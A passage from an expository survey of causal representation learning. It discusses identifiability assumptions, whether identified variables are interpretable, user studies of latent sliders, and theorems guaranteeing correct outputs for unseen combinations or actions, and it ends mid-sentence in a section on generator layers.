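If a decoder is invertible, the value of every latent variable can be recovered from every observation. Even simple images can violate this condition. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so we cannot determine its full angle from an image, nor can we determine the position of an object hidden behind another. Independent observation noise is less of a problem, because Buchholz and colleagues can extend their theory to include it.

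Von Kügelgen and colleagues also assume that the number of latent variables is known. This assumption is not always necessary. In the linear case, Squires and colleagues obtain the number from the rank of the data's covariance matrix. Under the assumptions of Buchholz and colleagues, any two models that explain all the environments must have the same number of latent variables.

It is harder to meet the requirement for single-variable interventions that together cover every latent variable. Squires and colleagues imagine exposing cells to different small molecules, each of which must completely disrupt one cellular mechanism without changing the others. They don't expect all molecules to be this selective, and suggest choosing those that are. They also provide a statistical test of some consequences of the single-variable assumption, so researchers can partly check it.

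Whether an intervention affects a single variable also depends on how we divide the world into variables. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the available interventions and shifts determine which variables a method can extract and how fine-grained those variables are. If every available molecule disrupts the same two processes, theorems based on single-variable interventions don't justify separating those processes. Varici and colleagues describe some results for interventions on several variables at once, but those results require other restrictions. For example, a 2024 theorem by Bing and colleagues requires a linear decoder and certain sparsity conditions.

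All these guarantees assume we know the distributions exactly, which would take unlimited data. With limited data, estimates can be far off even in the linear example. Suppose we know the first environment's distribution exactly and have 1,000 observations from the second. If the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4, the typical error in the estimated rotation is about 1.2 degrees. If it rises only to 1.1, the variables are still identifiable, but the typical error is about 19 degrees. Reducing that error to 1.2 degrees would take about 250 times as much data.

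Buchholz and colleagues leave the general question of how much data their method needs to future work, but their linear experiments used 50,000 observations per environment for only five latent variables. They found that training often missed the best solution when the interventions did not shift the mean, even though their theorem covers that case. *I Don't Need u* (2021) notes that iVAE's guarantee similarly requires infinite data, a sufficiently flexible encoder distribution, and the best possible value of the training objective.

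### Weaker aims and recent alternatives

Some questions don't require recovering the whole causal model. A biologist may only want to know which processes differ between healthy and diseased cells. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) aims to find the latent variables whose mechanisms have changed, without recovering the causal graph in each environment. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023) instead recovers the graph without learning the distributions of the latent variables. Moran and Aragam report that this paper's assumptions leave only one special kind of edge undetermined, and that dropping any one assumption allows counterexamples. But the biologist would need more than the graph to compute a latent variable from a cell's measurements.

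The 2026 theorems of Simon and colleagues and of Wu need no interventions because they restrict how the decoder behaves or how the latent variables cluster. In some applications, those restrictions may be easier to accept than the assumption of perfect interventions.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) relaxes a different assumption. Many methods for predicting a label across environments require researchers to say in advance how the label and the observed features are causally related. For instance, a disease causes symptoms, while other features may influence the disease. Each relation requires a different kind of independence from the environment, and enforcing the wrong kind can discard useful information. The paper's method considers three possible relations and gives most weight to the one whose independence condition it can satisfy while still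 predicting well.

They prove that the method finds the right relation if the environments are diverse enough, and they bound the number of samples it needs. But the method outputs features for predicting the label, and it is not guaranteed to identify individual latent variables. It therefore weakens the assumptions needed for robust prediction, but not those of the theorems in the table.

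## Whether identified causal variables are easier to interpret

Zhou and colleagues claim that causal models have "superior extrapolation and interpretability". We can use the identifiability theorems to check the claim about interpretability against the three requirements for an interpretable latent variable: repeatability, isolated control and nameability.

The theorems support repeatability best, because any two models that fit all the environments perfectly must learn the same variables, though possibly in a different order and on different scales. If a theorem allows each variable to be transformed separately, the spacing of values along each scale is also arbitrary. A continuous, invertible transformation of a single variable either preserves or reverses the order of its values. A learned temperature variable therefore still ranks places correctly, perhaps in reverse, but equal steps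 along it may not be equal steps in degrees.

Causal models also make it clearer what it means to control one variable in isolation. When a GAN edit meant to make a face older also adds glasses, it is hard to say whether the glasses are an error. A causal model predicts that making faces older will make glasses more common if it has an arrow from age to glasses, but not otherwise.

A latent variable can be identifiable without anyone knowing what it represents. Moran and Aragam point out that the components found by PCA are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. They distinguish whether a factor can be interpreted at all from whether it matches a meaningful concept. The decoder can help with the first question, for example by showing that a factor affects a group of genes with a known function. But what counts as meaningful depends on the context, since "size" may refer to the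 size of a physical object, a computer file or a population.

Someone therefore has to match the learned variables to known concepts, usually with labels. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) presents two methods for finding the variables' right order and scale from a few labelled examples. On one measure they did slightly worse than a neural network that needed 100 times as much computing time. Identification can thus reduce the need for labels but not remove it.

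The right names also depend on the reader. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, note that a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. They use "alignment" to mean a match between a model's variables and a particular person's concepts, and argue that disentanglement does not ensure it. For example, a variable could track temperature and nothing else but store ten temperature levels in a shuffled order, so that a higher value would not always mean a higher temperature.

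### Pixels, parts or objects

We can describe a picture of a car by its pixels, the car's parts, or the whole car's position and colour. Moran and Aragam argue that pixels are the wrong level for a causal model. Changing a single pixel rarely corresponds to anything a person would want to do, and the background covers different pixels in different pictures.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) describes one school of thought, in which causal variables are the aspects of a system that someone can intervene on. On this view, a car's wheel needs its own variable if a mechanic can remove it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that a learned variable may remain mixed with a few others when the interventions are imperfect.

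Research on causal abstraction studies when a high-level causal model is faithful to a more detailed one. Roughly, changing the details and then summarising the result should give the same answer as changing the summary directly. Suppose a light sensor faces a screen with two pixels of brightness p₁ and p₂:

reading := p₁ + p₂

Adding one unit to the total brightness raises the reading by one, whichever pixel we brighten. Total brightness is therefore a visual feature with a single, well-defined effect on the sensor. Now move the sensor closer to the second pixel:

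reading := p₁ + 3p₂

Adding one unit to the total brightness now raises the reading by one or by three, depending on which pixel is brightened, so total brightness no longer has a single effect. The weighted sum p₁ + 3p₂ has a single effect but, unlike total brightness, no everyday name. The best variable for predicting the effects of interventions can therefore differ from the one people find easiest to understand.

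### Building interpretable models or explaining trained ones

Moran and Aragam argue for building interpretable models from the start, because an explanation produced after training may not reflect what the model computes. They cite *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, a 2024 paper by Bilodeau and colleagues, as proof that many explanation methods are no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour.

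These impossibility results are a stronger argument against feature attribution than against sparse autoencoders or GAN directions. Feature attribution scores how much each input, such as a pixel, contributed to an output. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a classifier that responds to a photograph of a red sports car. A map of the important pixels can't show whether it responded to the car, its colour or its sportiness. With sparse autoencoders and GAN directions, researchers can change an activation or a code and see what happens to the image. These methods have a problem with repeatability, but a theorem about attribution does not show that they fail.

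Building concepts into a model does not guarantee that its variables will be easy to interpret either. Some classifiers must base their predictions on a layer of concepts, and Marconato and colleagues describe cases in which those concepts responded to parts of the input with no obvious meaning. Training with concept labels did not fully solve the problem, because information about one concept can leak into the variable for another.

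The best reply to Moran and Aragam is that post-hoc methods already work on large models. Buchholz and colleagues recovered five latent variables in their experiments, whereas researchers have trained sparse autoencoders with more than 12,000 features on an image generator with 12 billion parameters. Moran and Aragam acknowledge that practical advances in training generative models have not carried over directly to causal representation learning. Anyone who wants to understand a current image generator therefore has little choice but to study it after training.

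### Recovering only the concepts of interest

One way to combine the two approaches is to give up on recovering the whole code. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., 2024) defines a simple concept as a direction a in latent space. The concept's value for an image is ⟨a, z⟩, the sum of the latent variables z weighted by a. For example, if a represents redness, all images with the same value are equally red.

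Their data come from filtering instead of intervening. Someone starts with a broad collection of images and keeps those whose redness seems to be about b. Because this judgement is noisy, images with nearby values sometimes pass as well. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the filtered and original densities satisfy

log p_red(z) − log p(z) = −⟨a, z⟩²/2σ² + b⟨a, z⟩/σ² + constant

As with iVAE, the decoder's volume term cancels when we compare the two collections. The difference depends on the code only through the concept's value, so a model can learn redness without learning everything else about the images.

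Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 datasets, the original and n + 1 filtered ones, are typically enough to identify n concepts. Five concepts in a latent space of 1,000 dimensions would therefore require seven datasets, while most theorems that recover the full code require about 1,000. The decoder must be differentiable and map different codes to different images, and no concept's direction may be a weighted sum of the others. The filters must also vary enough. For example, separating redness from size requires one dataset filtered by redness but not size, and another by size but not redness. The concepts' values are then identifiable up to order, scale and a shift.

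This approach makes the concepts easier to name, because the person who filtered the images knows what they were looking for. But filtering is observation, not intervention. The theorem guarantees that a model can read a concept from an image, but it doesn't determine which change to the code would alter that concept without affecting anything else.

On artificial data with two to four concepts, the learned values had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also applied their ideas to LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They shifted its activations towards truthful answers, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best existing method they tested. They assumed that LLaMA already represented truthfulness as a direction, so this experiment does not test the identifiability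 theorem.

### Causal minimality in image generators

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tries to give sparse autoencoders a causal justification. In its model, parts cause wholes, so a picture shows a bicycle because the wheels, frame and handlebars are arranged the right way. Looking only at pictures of bicycles makes the parts depend on each other, much as deleting squares on the right made shape and position dependent. The model therefore needs no causal arrows between the parts to explain this dependence.

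The key assumption is causal minimality, which says that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data, where "simplest" means having few connections. Every part must belong to a set of wholes that share only that part. For instance, if "car" depends on wheels and doors while "bicycle" depends on wheels and handlebars, the two wholes share only wheels. If every whole with wheels also had doors, the theorem could not separate wheels from doors. Kong and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model trained only on examples of knights on horses will learn knight and horse as a single concept.

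The theorem uses image captions as its auxiliary variable. Captions identify groups of high-level visual concepts, and the overlaps between the groups isolate individual concepts. Those concepts are then the auxiliary variables for the next, more detailed level. The theorem also assumes that each image determines the value of every concept, that the densities are smooth, and that detailed concepts respond differently enough to changes in higher-level ones. Under these conditions, a model that fits the data with no more connections than the true model recovers each concept, although the concepts may be in a different order and each may be transformed separately.

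Kong and colleagues applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders at three noise levels and used a standard causal discovery algorithm to look for links between the features. They then measured how much of the image the most active feature covered, and how much the image changed when they switched that feature off:

| Noise level | Share of image covered | Perceptual change (0 is none) |
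|---|---|---|
| High | 53% | 0.220 |
| Middle | 30% | 0.020 |
| Low | 27% | 0.002 |

Features at high noise levels had broader effects. In one example, changing a high-level feature altered a cat's whole face, while changing a low-level one altered only its eyes. This pattern fits the proposed hierarchy, but it is only weak evidence for causal minimality because earlier studies had already found that diffusion models form large shapes before details.

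The features were also useful for control. On a set of prompts designed to make the model produce nudity, suppressing the relevant feature cut the share of images that a detector flagged from 98.7% to 0.7%. On Flux, the generator with 12 billion parameters, the share fell from 27.2% to 3.3%. However, an earlier method based on sparse autoencoders had already reached 2.0% on Stable Diffusion without the causal graph, so successful control does not show that the features are the true latent variables.

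The method also does not match the theorem. The autoencoders limit how many features are active at once, whereas the theorem limits how many parts feed into each whole. In a test on 100 images of pandas, allowing ten active features gave less overlap between features and better coverage of the image than allowing four or 100. Ten is therefore a sensible setting for inspecting the model, but the experiment had no known latent variables to compare the features with. Kong and colleagues also say that naming an identified feature still requires human judgement.

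### Testing latent codes on people

Researchers often judge for themselves whether a latent variable is interpretable. *CausalVAE* (2020), for example, changes one value in the latent code and examines the resulting image. It also measures how much information the code shares with concept labels. Neither test shows whether other people can understand the variable.

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this directly. Participants saw a starting image and a target image, with a slider for each continuous latent variable. They had to move the sliders until the images nearly matched, but could skip a question after a set time. The researchers expected people to match the images faster and more reliably if they understood the sliders.

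They compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a model that used the true factors. The data were dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave. Fifteen workers from the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk did the task for each dataset. The table shows how many questions they completed, with each model's DCI disentanglement score in brackets:

| Dataset | Autoencoder | VAE | True factors |
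|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 15% (0.14) | 51% (0.40) | 75% (1.00) |
| Sinelines | 34% (0.21) | 63% (0.40) | 83% (1.00) |

This is good evidence that disentanglement helps people use a latent code. But even with the true factors, participants failed a quarter of the dSprites questions. The VAE had the same DCI score, 0.40, on both datasets, but participants found it almost as easy as the true factors on Sinelines and much harder on dSprites. One person who tried the dSprites VAE was confused that two sliders moved the shape diagonally.

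Ross and colleagues then tested models of handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown, on another 105 workers. With five latent variables, completion rates were 38% for the autoencoder, 40% for the VAE and 62% for β-TCVAE. A version of β-TCVAE trained with digit labels, which had a separate control for choosing the digit, had the highest rate, at 73%. The study excluded workers who failed every question, which probably made the worst models look better than they were.

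In a smaller study, ten students thought aloud and could label the sliders. For the model trained with digit labels, they largely agreed on names such as "digit" and "rotation". For one slider in the ordinary β-TCVAE, their names included "thickness", "closedness" and "2-0". One student felt able to understand some sliders without being able to describe them: "you know what you mean but there's not an agreed upon word for it". People can therefore control a variable without being able to name it, as is also possible in theory.

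A simpler test gave misleading results. Participants saw examples with low, medium and high values of one variable and had to classify a new image. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time for the entangled autoencoder and 65% for the true factors, though the difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Participants in the think-aloud sessions said they just matched the pictures by eye. Rows of images that vary one latent variable are often used to present a model as interpretable, so this result is a reason to treat them with caution.

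No published user study appears to have tested causally identified latent variables. The results from Ross and colleagues don't settle how well people would understand such variables, because each slider in their task could move without affecting the others. In a causal model of the weather, raising the altitude would also lower the temperature. People might find that natural, or they might find it easier to control altitude and R, the part of the temperature that altitude does not explain, even though R is not one of the causal variables.

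## What guarantees correct output outside the training data

Identifiability theorems determine which latent variables produced the training data, but not what the decoder outputs for a code that never occurred in training. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme case in *Interaction Asymmetry*. Suppose ten latent variables always change together, so that each value of one occurs with only one value of each of the others. The training codes then lie along a single curve in a ten-dimensional space. A model can recover all ten variables perfectly along that curve and still produce arbitrary output for codes off it.

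Brady and colleagues conclude that assumptions about the distribution of the latent variables, including data from interventions, do not ensure recombination, which requires some restriction on the form of the decoder. Interventions can help directly by adding the missing combinations to the training data. For example, a model can learn from images in which someone has placed squares in the right half, but squares on the right are then no longer outside the training data.

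Any guarantee about new cases therefore needs an assumption that links them to the cases in the training data.

### Adding up separate effects

The simplest such assumption is that each factor makes its own separate contribution. Suppose a decoder outputs a single number, and the training data contain three of the four combinations of two factors:

| First factor | Second factor | Output |
|---|---|---|
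| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | ? |

Raising the first factor adds 5 and raising the second adds 3, so an additive decoder predicts 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 for the missing combination. But the true process might contain an interaction that adds another 3 when both factors are 1, which makes the answer 13. Or the factors might multiply the output by 3.5 and 2.5, which makes it 17.5. All three processes give the same outputs for the first three rows, so we can't tell which is correct by collecting more data from those rows.

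Lachapelle and colleagues study decoders that are restricted to sums:

f(z) = Σ_B f_B(z_B)

Each z_B is a block of latent variables, such as one ball's horizontal and vertical position, and f_B draws only that ball. Variables can interact in any way within a block but not across blocks.

They prove that an additive model that reconstructs the training images perfectly recovers the blocks, up to their order and a transformation within each block. The main conditions are:

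- The true decoder is also additive, smooth and invertible.
- Each block's effect on the image is sufficiently nonlinear. A linear decoder stays additive after any rotation of the code, so additivity could not rule the rotation out.
- Each block's own decoder gives different images for different values.
- The training codes form one connected region. Otherwise a block could track one ball in one region and the other ball in another.

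Each learned f_B matches a true one, except for a possible added constant image, and these constants cancel in the sum. In the numerical example, one model might split the starting value of 2 into 0 + 2 and another into 1 + 1, but both predict 10. So if a model draws each ball correctly at every position that ball takes in training, it also draws every pair of those positions correctly, including pairs absent from training.

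The guarantee comes entirely from the form of the decoder, so it requires no interventions and holds even if the factors are statistically dependent or cause one another.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested it on images of two balls that move up and down and are never both in the upper half during training. On images with both balls in the upper half, the additive model's latent variables had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the true heights, compared with 0.74 for an ordinary decoder. The additive model also reconstructed those images with much smaller errors, although both models had fitted the training images closely.

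How we divide the code into blocks determines what the guarantee covers. With one block per ball, it covers new pairs of positions, but not a single ball whose two coordinates never occurred together in training. Giving each coordinate its own block would cover that case too, but the decoder would then have to draw a ball by adding an image for one coordinate to an image for the other. Liang and colleagues found this mistake in trained networks. Additivity is a good assumption for separate balls, but not for the coordinates of a single ball or for the missing squares, whose shape and position interact.

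### Occlusion and shadows

Even separate objects break additivity when one hides another. Suppose the background is black, with brightness 0, and a grey ball alone gives a pixel brightness 0.5, while a brighter ball alone gives it 0.8. If the brighter ball is in front of the grey one, the pixel should be 0.8, but an additive decoder gives 1.3. Lachapelle and colleagues left such images out of their data.

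Shadows cause a different error. Suppose a shadow halves a floor's brightness, so a pale floor drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and a dark floor drops from 0.4 to 0.2. An additive decoder that fits the pale floor subtracts 0.4 for the shadow on either floor, so it predicts 0 for the dark floor in shadow instead of 0.2.

The theorem can easily accommodate the shadow, because it still applies if the decoder is additive after a known invertible transformation of the pixels, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. No such transformation works for occlusion. In a sum, the grey ball has the same effect whether or not another ball is in front of it, but in the picture it has an effect only when nothing covers it.

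Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow occlusion by assuming that researchers know the rule for combining the parts:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each φ renders one part, and the composition function C combines the rendered parts, for example by laying one over another. The model has to learn the φs but not C. It also receives the true factor values during training, so it has no latent variables to discover.

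The theorem requires every value of every part to occur somewhere in the training data. The data must also vary enough to reveal the whole of each part. If a front object always hides the same corner of the object behind it, no amount of data can show what that corner looks like.

The proof uses the chain rule:

∂f/∂zₖ = (∂C/∂φₖ)(∂φₖ/∂zₖ)

The left side is how the image changes with zₖ, which we can get from the data, and C is known. If enough images show the same part with different objects in front of it, we can solve for how φₖ changes with zₖ. Adding up these changes from a known starting point gives φₖ for every value in the training data, and C then gives the image for every combination of those values. This calculation is needed only for the proof. In practice, ordinary training on images and their factor values is enough.

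Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem on images of two small shapes, or sprites, that vary in position, shape, size and colour. In the main experiment, one sprite kept to a fixed configuration or two while the other varied, and the test used all combinations:

| Model | Training data | R² on familiar combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole image | Main experiment | 0.95 | −0.50 |
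| One network per sprite, known C | Main experiment | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| One network per sprite, known C | Some positions missing | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One network per sprite, known C | Sprites always close together | – | 0.59 |

With an R² of −0.50, the ordinary network did worse than always predicting the average, even though it had the true factors. The third row shows a limit of the guarantee, because the overall score fell only slightly but the errors occurred exactly at the missing positions. In the last row, the front sprite always hid part of the one behind it. Another version of the model used transparency, which violates the theorem's conditions, and still reached 0.98, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

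Knowing C is realistic for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music. Wiedemer and colleagues note that it is not realistic for language, where a model would have to learn how the parts combine.

### Learning a limited interaction

Brady and colleagues let the model learn interactions between groups of latent variables, as long as the interactions are simple:

f(z) = Σₖ fₖ(zₖ) + Σ c_α z^α

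The first sum is an additive decoder. The second contains products of variables from different groups, such as 3z₁z₂, with constant coefficients and degree at most n. If the true and learned decoders both have this form everywhere, and the model separates the groups correctly on the training data, it also decodes every recombination correctly. Brady and colleagues prove this for n up to 2, where n = 1 gives the additive decoder, and conjecture that it holds for larger n.

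The numerical example shows what this adds. Let the two factors a and b vary continuously between 0 and 1, and let the true output be

2 + 5a + 3b + 3ab

Suppose the training data cover everything except the region where a and b are both above 0.5. At a = b = 0.4, the separate effects give 5.2, but the actual output is 5.68. The extra 0.48 equals 3 × 0.4 × 0.4, so the model can learn the coefficient 3 and correctly predict 13 at (1, 1). The model could not learn this coefficient from the three rows of the original table because at least one factor was 0 in each row.

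The prediction is right only if the interaction keeps the same form inside the gap. If the extra 3 appeared only when both factors passed 0.5, the training data would look perfectly additive and the model would predict 10. Researchers can check for interactions among the combinations they have, but not in the missing region.

Enforcing the theorem's conditions exactly is too slow for large models, so Brady and colleagues train a transformer decoder with a penalty on pixels that use information from several groups at once. On rendered scenes, the penalised model separated the objects fairly well and could still show one object's reflection in another, which a more restricted decoder could not. The experiments measured only disentanglement and did not test recombination.

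A model that has to analyse unfamiliar images also needs an encoder that works on them. *Lost in Latent Space* showed that encoders often misplace unseen combinations. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) addresses this by regularising the encoder using the structure of the decoder, which does extend to new combinations of objects.

### Predicting the effect of a new action

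None of the recombination theorems covers a factor value beyond the training range. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study a case that does go beyond the range. Suppose a trial tested doses of a drug up to some limit, and we want to predict the average outcome at a higher dose. In their model, called Rep4Ex, an action A changes latent variables Z, which determine both the measurements X and the outcome Y:

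Z := MA + V

X := g(Z)

Y := ℓ(Z) + U

The noise terms V and U may depend on each other, so an unobserved cause can influence both the latent variables and the outcome. The action must be independent of V and U, as in a randomised trial.

Fitting a curve to outcomes and doses is not enough. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two models of this kind can agree on the average outcome for every action in the training range and disagree outside it. Their solution relies on these conditions:

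- The action has a linear effect on the latent variables.
- V can take any value, however rarely.
- The actions can move the latent variables in every direction, which requires at least as many action variables as latent variables.
- Different latent values always give different measurements, and the measurements contain no extra noise.

For example, let A lie between −1 and 1 during training, let Z = A + V with V a standard Gaussian, and let Y = Z² + U. The true average outcome of action a is a² + 1. To predict the outcome for a = 3, the method works as follows:

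1. It recovers Z from the measurements X.
2. It regresses Z on A, which shows that raising A by 1 raises Z by 1. Subtracting A from Z then gives V for each case.
3. It fits the outcome as a sum of a function of Z and a function of V. The function of V absorbs the influence of unobserved causes, a technique from econometrics known as the control function approach.
4. It adds 3 to each V and averages the fitted function of Z over the results, which gives 3² + 1 = 10.

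The last step requires knowing the function of Z at values around 3. Because V varies, Z is above 3 in about 0.4% of the training cases, even though A never exceeds 1. The method therefore extrapolates in the action but not in the latent variable. In theory this works for any action, but for a = 10 the relevant values of Z would be so rare that no realistic dataset would contain them.

Step 1 is the hard part, because an ordinary autoencoder might learn a distorted variable such as Z³. Under action a, the average of Z³ is a³ + 3a, which is not linear in a. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore penalise an autoencoder when its average code is not linear in the action. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, an invertible encoder whose average code is linear in the action recovers Z up to an affine map.

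The learned variables may therefore still be mixed, but this does not affect the prediction because the function fitted in step 3 can undo the mixing. So the extrapolation guarantee does not require interpretable variables.

All the tests used simulated data. With 10,000 observations and a single action variable, extrapolation was almost perfect when the training actions ranged from −1.2 to 1.2, and worse when the range was narrower. A neural network that predicted the outcome directly from the action failed outside the training range. Tests with several action variables gave similar results, although training was harder.

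The tests do not cover cases where the effect of the action stops being linear. Suppose a drug has no further effect on Z above a dose of 2, so that Z = 2 + V for every higher dose. The training data would be the same and the method would still predict 10 for a dose of 3, but the true average would be 5.

### Perturbations that add in latent space

*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) makes a similar assumption about perturbations such as drugs or changes to genes:

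z_perturbed = z_base + Wa

The vector a describes the perturbation, and the unknown matrix W turns it into a shift of the latent variables. If a model has learned the shifts for two drugs, it can add them to predict the effect of giving both.

Shifts that add in latent space need not add in the measurements. Suppose the measurement is 2^z and a cell starts at z = 0, where the measurement is 1. Drug A alone shifts z by 1 and drug B alone shifts it by 2, giving measurements of 2 and 4. Together they shift z by 3, which gives 8, whereas adding their separate changes to the starting measurement would give only 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. A nonlinear decoder can therefore represent some interactions between drugs, but not every kind. If one drug blocks the other, for instance, their latent shifts no longer add.

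The same density comparisons that identify the latent variables in iVAE help explain why the prediction extends to new combinations. If the unperturbed values of z follow a standard Gaussian, the log-densities under the treatments differ from the unperturbed log-density by

drug A: z − 0.5

drug B: 2z − 2

both drugs: 3z − 4.5

The last expression is the sum of the other two minus 2, which is the product of the two shifts. Two models that agree on the separate drugs must therefore also agree on the combination. Without additivity or some other rule, the expression for the two drugs together could be anything.

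For a decoder without noise, the paper proves that sufficiently diverse training perturbations identify the latent code and the relative effects of those perturbations, up to a rotation or reflection. This is enough for prediction because rotating the code also rotates the effects, and the decoder can reverse the rotation.

Measuring a cell often destroys it, so researchers usually cannot observe the same cell with and without a drug. The method instead compares populations. It shifts the codes of observed cells, decodes the shifted codes, and uses a measure called the energy score to make the simulated population match the real one.

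### Features that determine a description

In *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use causal structure to try to avoid assumptions about the form of the decoder. Their framework, SEDGE, is for requests such as "a peacock eating ice cream" when the training data contain peacocks, and other animals eating ice cream, but no peacocks eating ice cream.

Text-to-image models usually treat the text as the cause of the image's features. This creates a problem for features that depend on both parts of a request, such as the beak of a peacock eating ice cream, because the training data contain no examples where both parts hold. In SEDGE, the features instead determine whether an image satisfies each part of the request, which Zhang and colleagues call a specification. A model can then learn separately which features suit a peacock and which suit an animal eating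 ice cream.

The key assumption is that specifications s₁ and s₂ are independent once the features v are known:

p(s₁, s₂ | v) = p(s₁ | v) p(s₂ | v)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is also an additivity assumption, but it applies to log-probabilities instead of pixels. The assumption comes from the causal graph, which has no arrows between specifications.

If the specifications share no features, and the features of one do not influence those of the other, the distribution for the new combination is identifiable. We can draw the features for "peacock" from images of peacocks and the features for "eating ice cream" from images of animals eating ice cream.

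If the specifications share a feature c, its distribution for the new combination is proportional to

p(c | s₁) p(c | s₂) / p(c)

Suppose 20% of peacocks, 60% of animals eating ice cream, and 30% of all animals have their heads lowered. The formula gives a weight of 0.2 × 0.6/0.3 = 0.40 for a lowered head and 0.8 × 0.4/0.7 = 0.46 for a raised one. Dividing 0.40 by the sum of the weights, about 47% of peacocks eating ice cream should have their heads lowered.

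But these percentages have to include the peacocks eating ice cream, which are absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the distribution is therefore not identifiable in general. It is approximately identifiable if such cases are rare in the world, because leaving them out hardly changes the percentages. Even when they are common, a model can construct some valid examples by choosing a head position that occurs with each specification separately.

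In simulations, Zhang and colleagues measured the discrepancy between the generated features and the true ones. Dropping the independence assumption from the model raised the discrepancy from 0.047 to 0.069, while no longer encouraging sparse links between features and specifications made almost no difference. In another set of tests, they generated the data with the causal direction reversed. The discrepancy rose only from 0.036 to 0.041 when the specifications shared no features, but to 0.086 when they shared some. The causal direction therefore mattered mainly for shared features, as the theory predicts.

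The image results are much less clear. Zhang and colleagues built SEDGE on an image generator called SANA and wrote 75 prompts for combinations that did not appear in the training prompts. When GPT-4o scored how well the images matched the prompts, SEDGE got 53.0%, SANA 51.9% and Aligner, an earlier method that also uses learned concepts, 50.0%. Some of the published examples are clearly better, such as a peacock that eats the ice cream instead of just touching it. But a 1.1-point advantage on 75 prompts, reported without a margin of error, is weak evidence that the method extrapolates better.

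The theorems also apply only to the features. After SEDGE selects features for a peacock eating ice cream, a decoder still has to combine them into an image, and the causal graph does not guarantee that the image will be correct.

### Recognising a class under unfamiliar conditions

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, consider the easier task of labeling an unfamiliar image rather than generating one. They divide the latent variables into c, which determines the label and has a familiar value, and s, which takes a value outside the training data. In a photograph of a cow on the moon, c represents the cow and s the background. The two may be correlated in the training data, as cows and pasture are. The model has to recover c from as little as one unfamiliar image.

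This is provably possible under either of two sets of conditions. If s affects few enough pixels, as in the example of the cow on the moon, it can move any distance from its training values because the remaining pixels still identify the class.

If s can affect every pixel, as a change of camera angle does, it must stay close to its training values. The classes must also be finite in number and clearly separated. Suppose that, at the last angle in the training data, images of cats and dogs are at least 10 units apart, and that each extra degree changes an image by at most 1 unit. An image of a cat taken 4 degrees past that angle is then within 4 units of the same cat at the last training angle, and at least 6 units from any dog at the last training angle. At 6 degrees past, the image could be closer to a dog.

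Kong and colleagues report that ideas from the theory also improved two existing methods for adapting classifiers to unfamiliar images. The guarantee does not restrict the decoder to a particular formula, but it applies only to labels, so a model that correctly labels a cow on the moon may still be unable to draw the moon.

### What causal structure contributes

The table separates the causal assumptions behind each guarantee from the other assumptions that link the training data to new cases:

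| Guarantee | Causal assumption | Other assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lachapelle and colleagues | None | The effects of separate blocks add |
| Wiedemer and colleagues | None | Researchers know how the parts combine |
| Brady and colleagues | None | Interactions are simple and have the same form everywhere |
| Saengkyongam and colleagues | A new action changes Z but not how Z determines X and Y | The action's effect is linear and V can take any value |
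| *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling* | A perturbation changes the latent variables but not the decoder | Shifts add |
| Zhang and colleagues | Features determine specifications, which do not influence each other | Specifications share no features, or the missing cases are rare |
| Kong and colleagues | The label depends only on c | The change affects few pixels, or is small and the classes are well separated |

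Causal structure matters most in SEDGE, where it supplies the independence that lets a model combine specifications. In the guarantees for new actions and perturbations, it identifies which parts of the process stay the same. These guarantees also rely on linearity, additivity or noise that covers the relevant values to establish how those parts behave for new inputs.

What a model learns about altitude and temperature from weather stations in Austria or Switzerland carries over to the other country, but the highest stations are only about 3.5 kilometres above sea level. In the standard model of the atmosphere, the temperature is 15°C at sea level and falls by 6.5°C per kilometre up to 11 kilometres, then stays at −56.5°C for the next 9 kilometres. A line fitted to the stations would predict −82.5°C at 15 kilometres, which is 26 degrees too cold, even though the model has the right causal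 direction and the mechanism has not changed.

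## Treating the layers of a trained generator as causal mechanisms

Most causal methods look for causal variables in a generator's input code. But a generator computes its image layer by layer, and each layer's output directly causes the next layer's output. A trained generator is therefore already a structural causal model of its own computation, and researchers can intervene on any part of it. Besserve and colleagues looked for internal parts that correspond to separate mechanisms in the world, so that changing one part changes one property of the image.

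A generator's internal variables can also separate correlated properties, such as skin and hair colour, which the coordinates of the code cannot do because they are usually independent. Two groups of internal variables can depend on the same coordinates, so they can be correlated even though researchers can change one group without changing the other.

### Finding modules by swapping activations

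The output of a convolutional layer is a stack of grids called channels, and each cell of a grid affects a limited region of the image. The method mixes two images inside the network:

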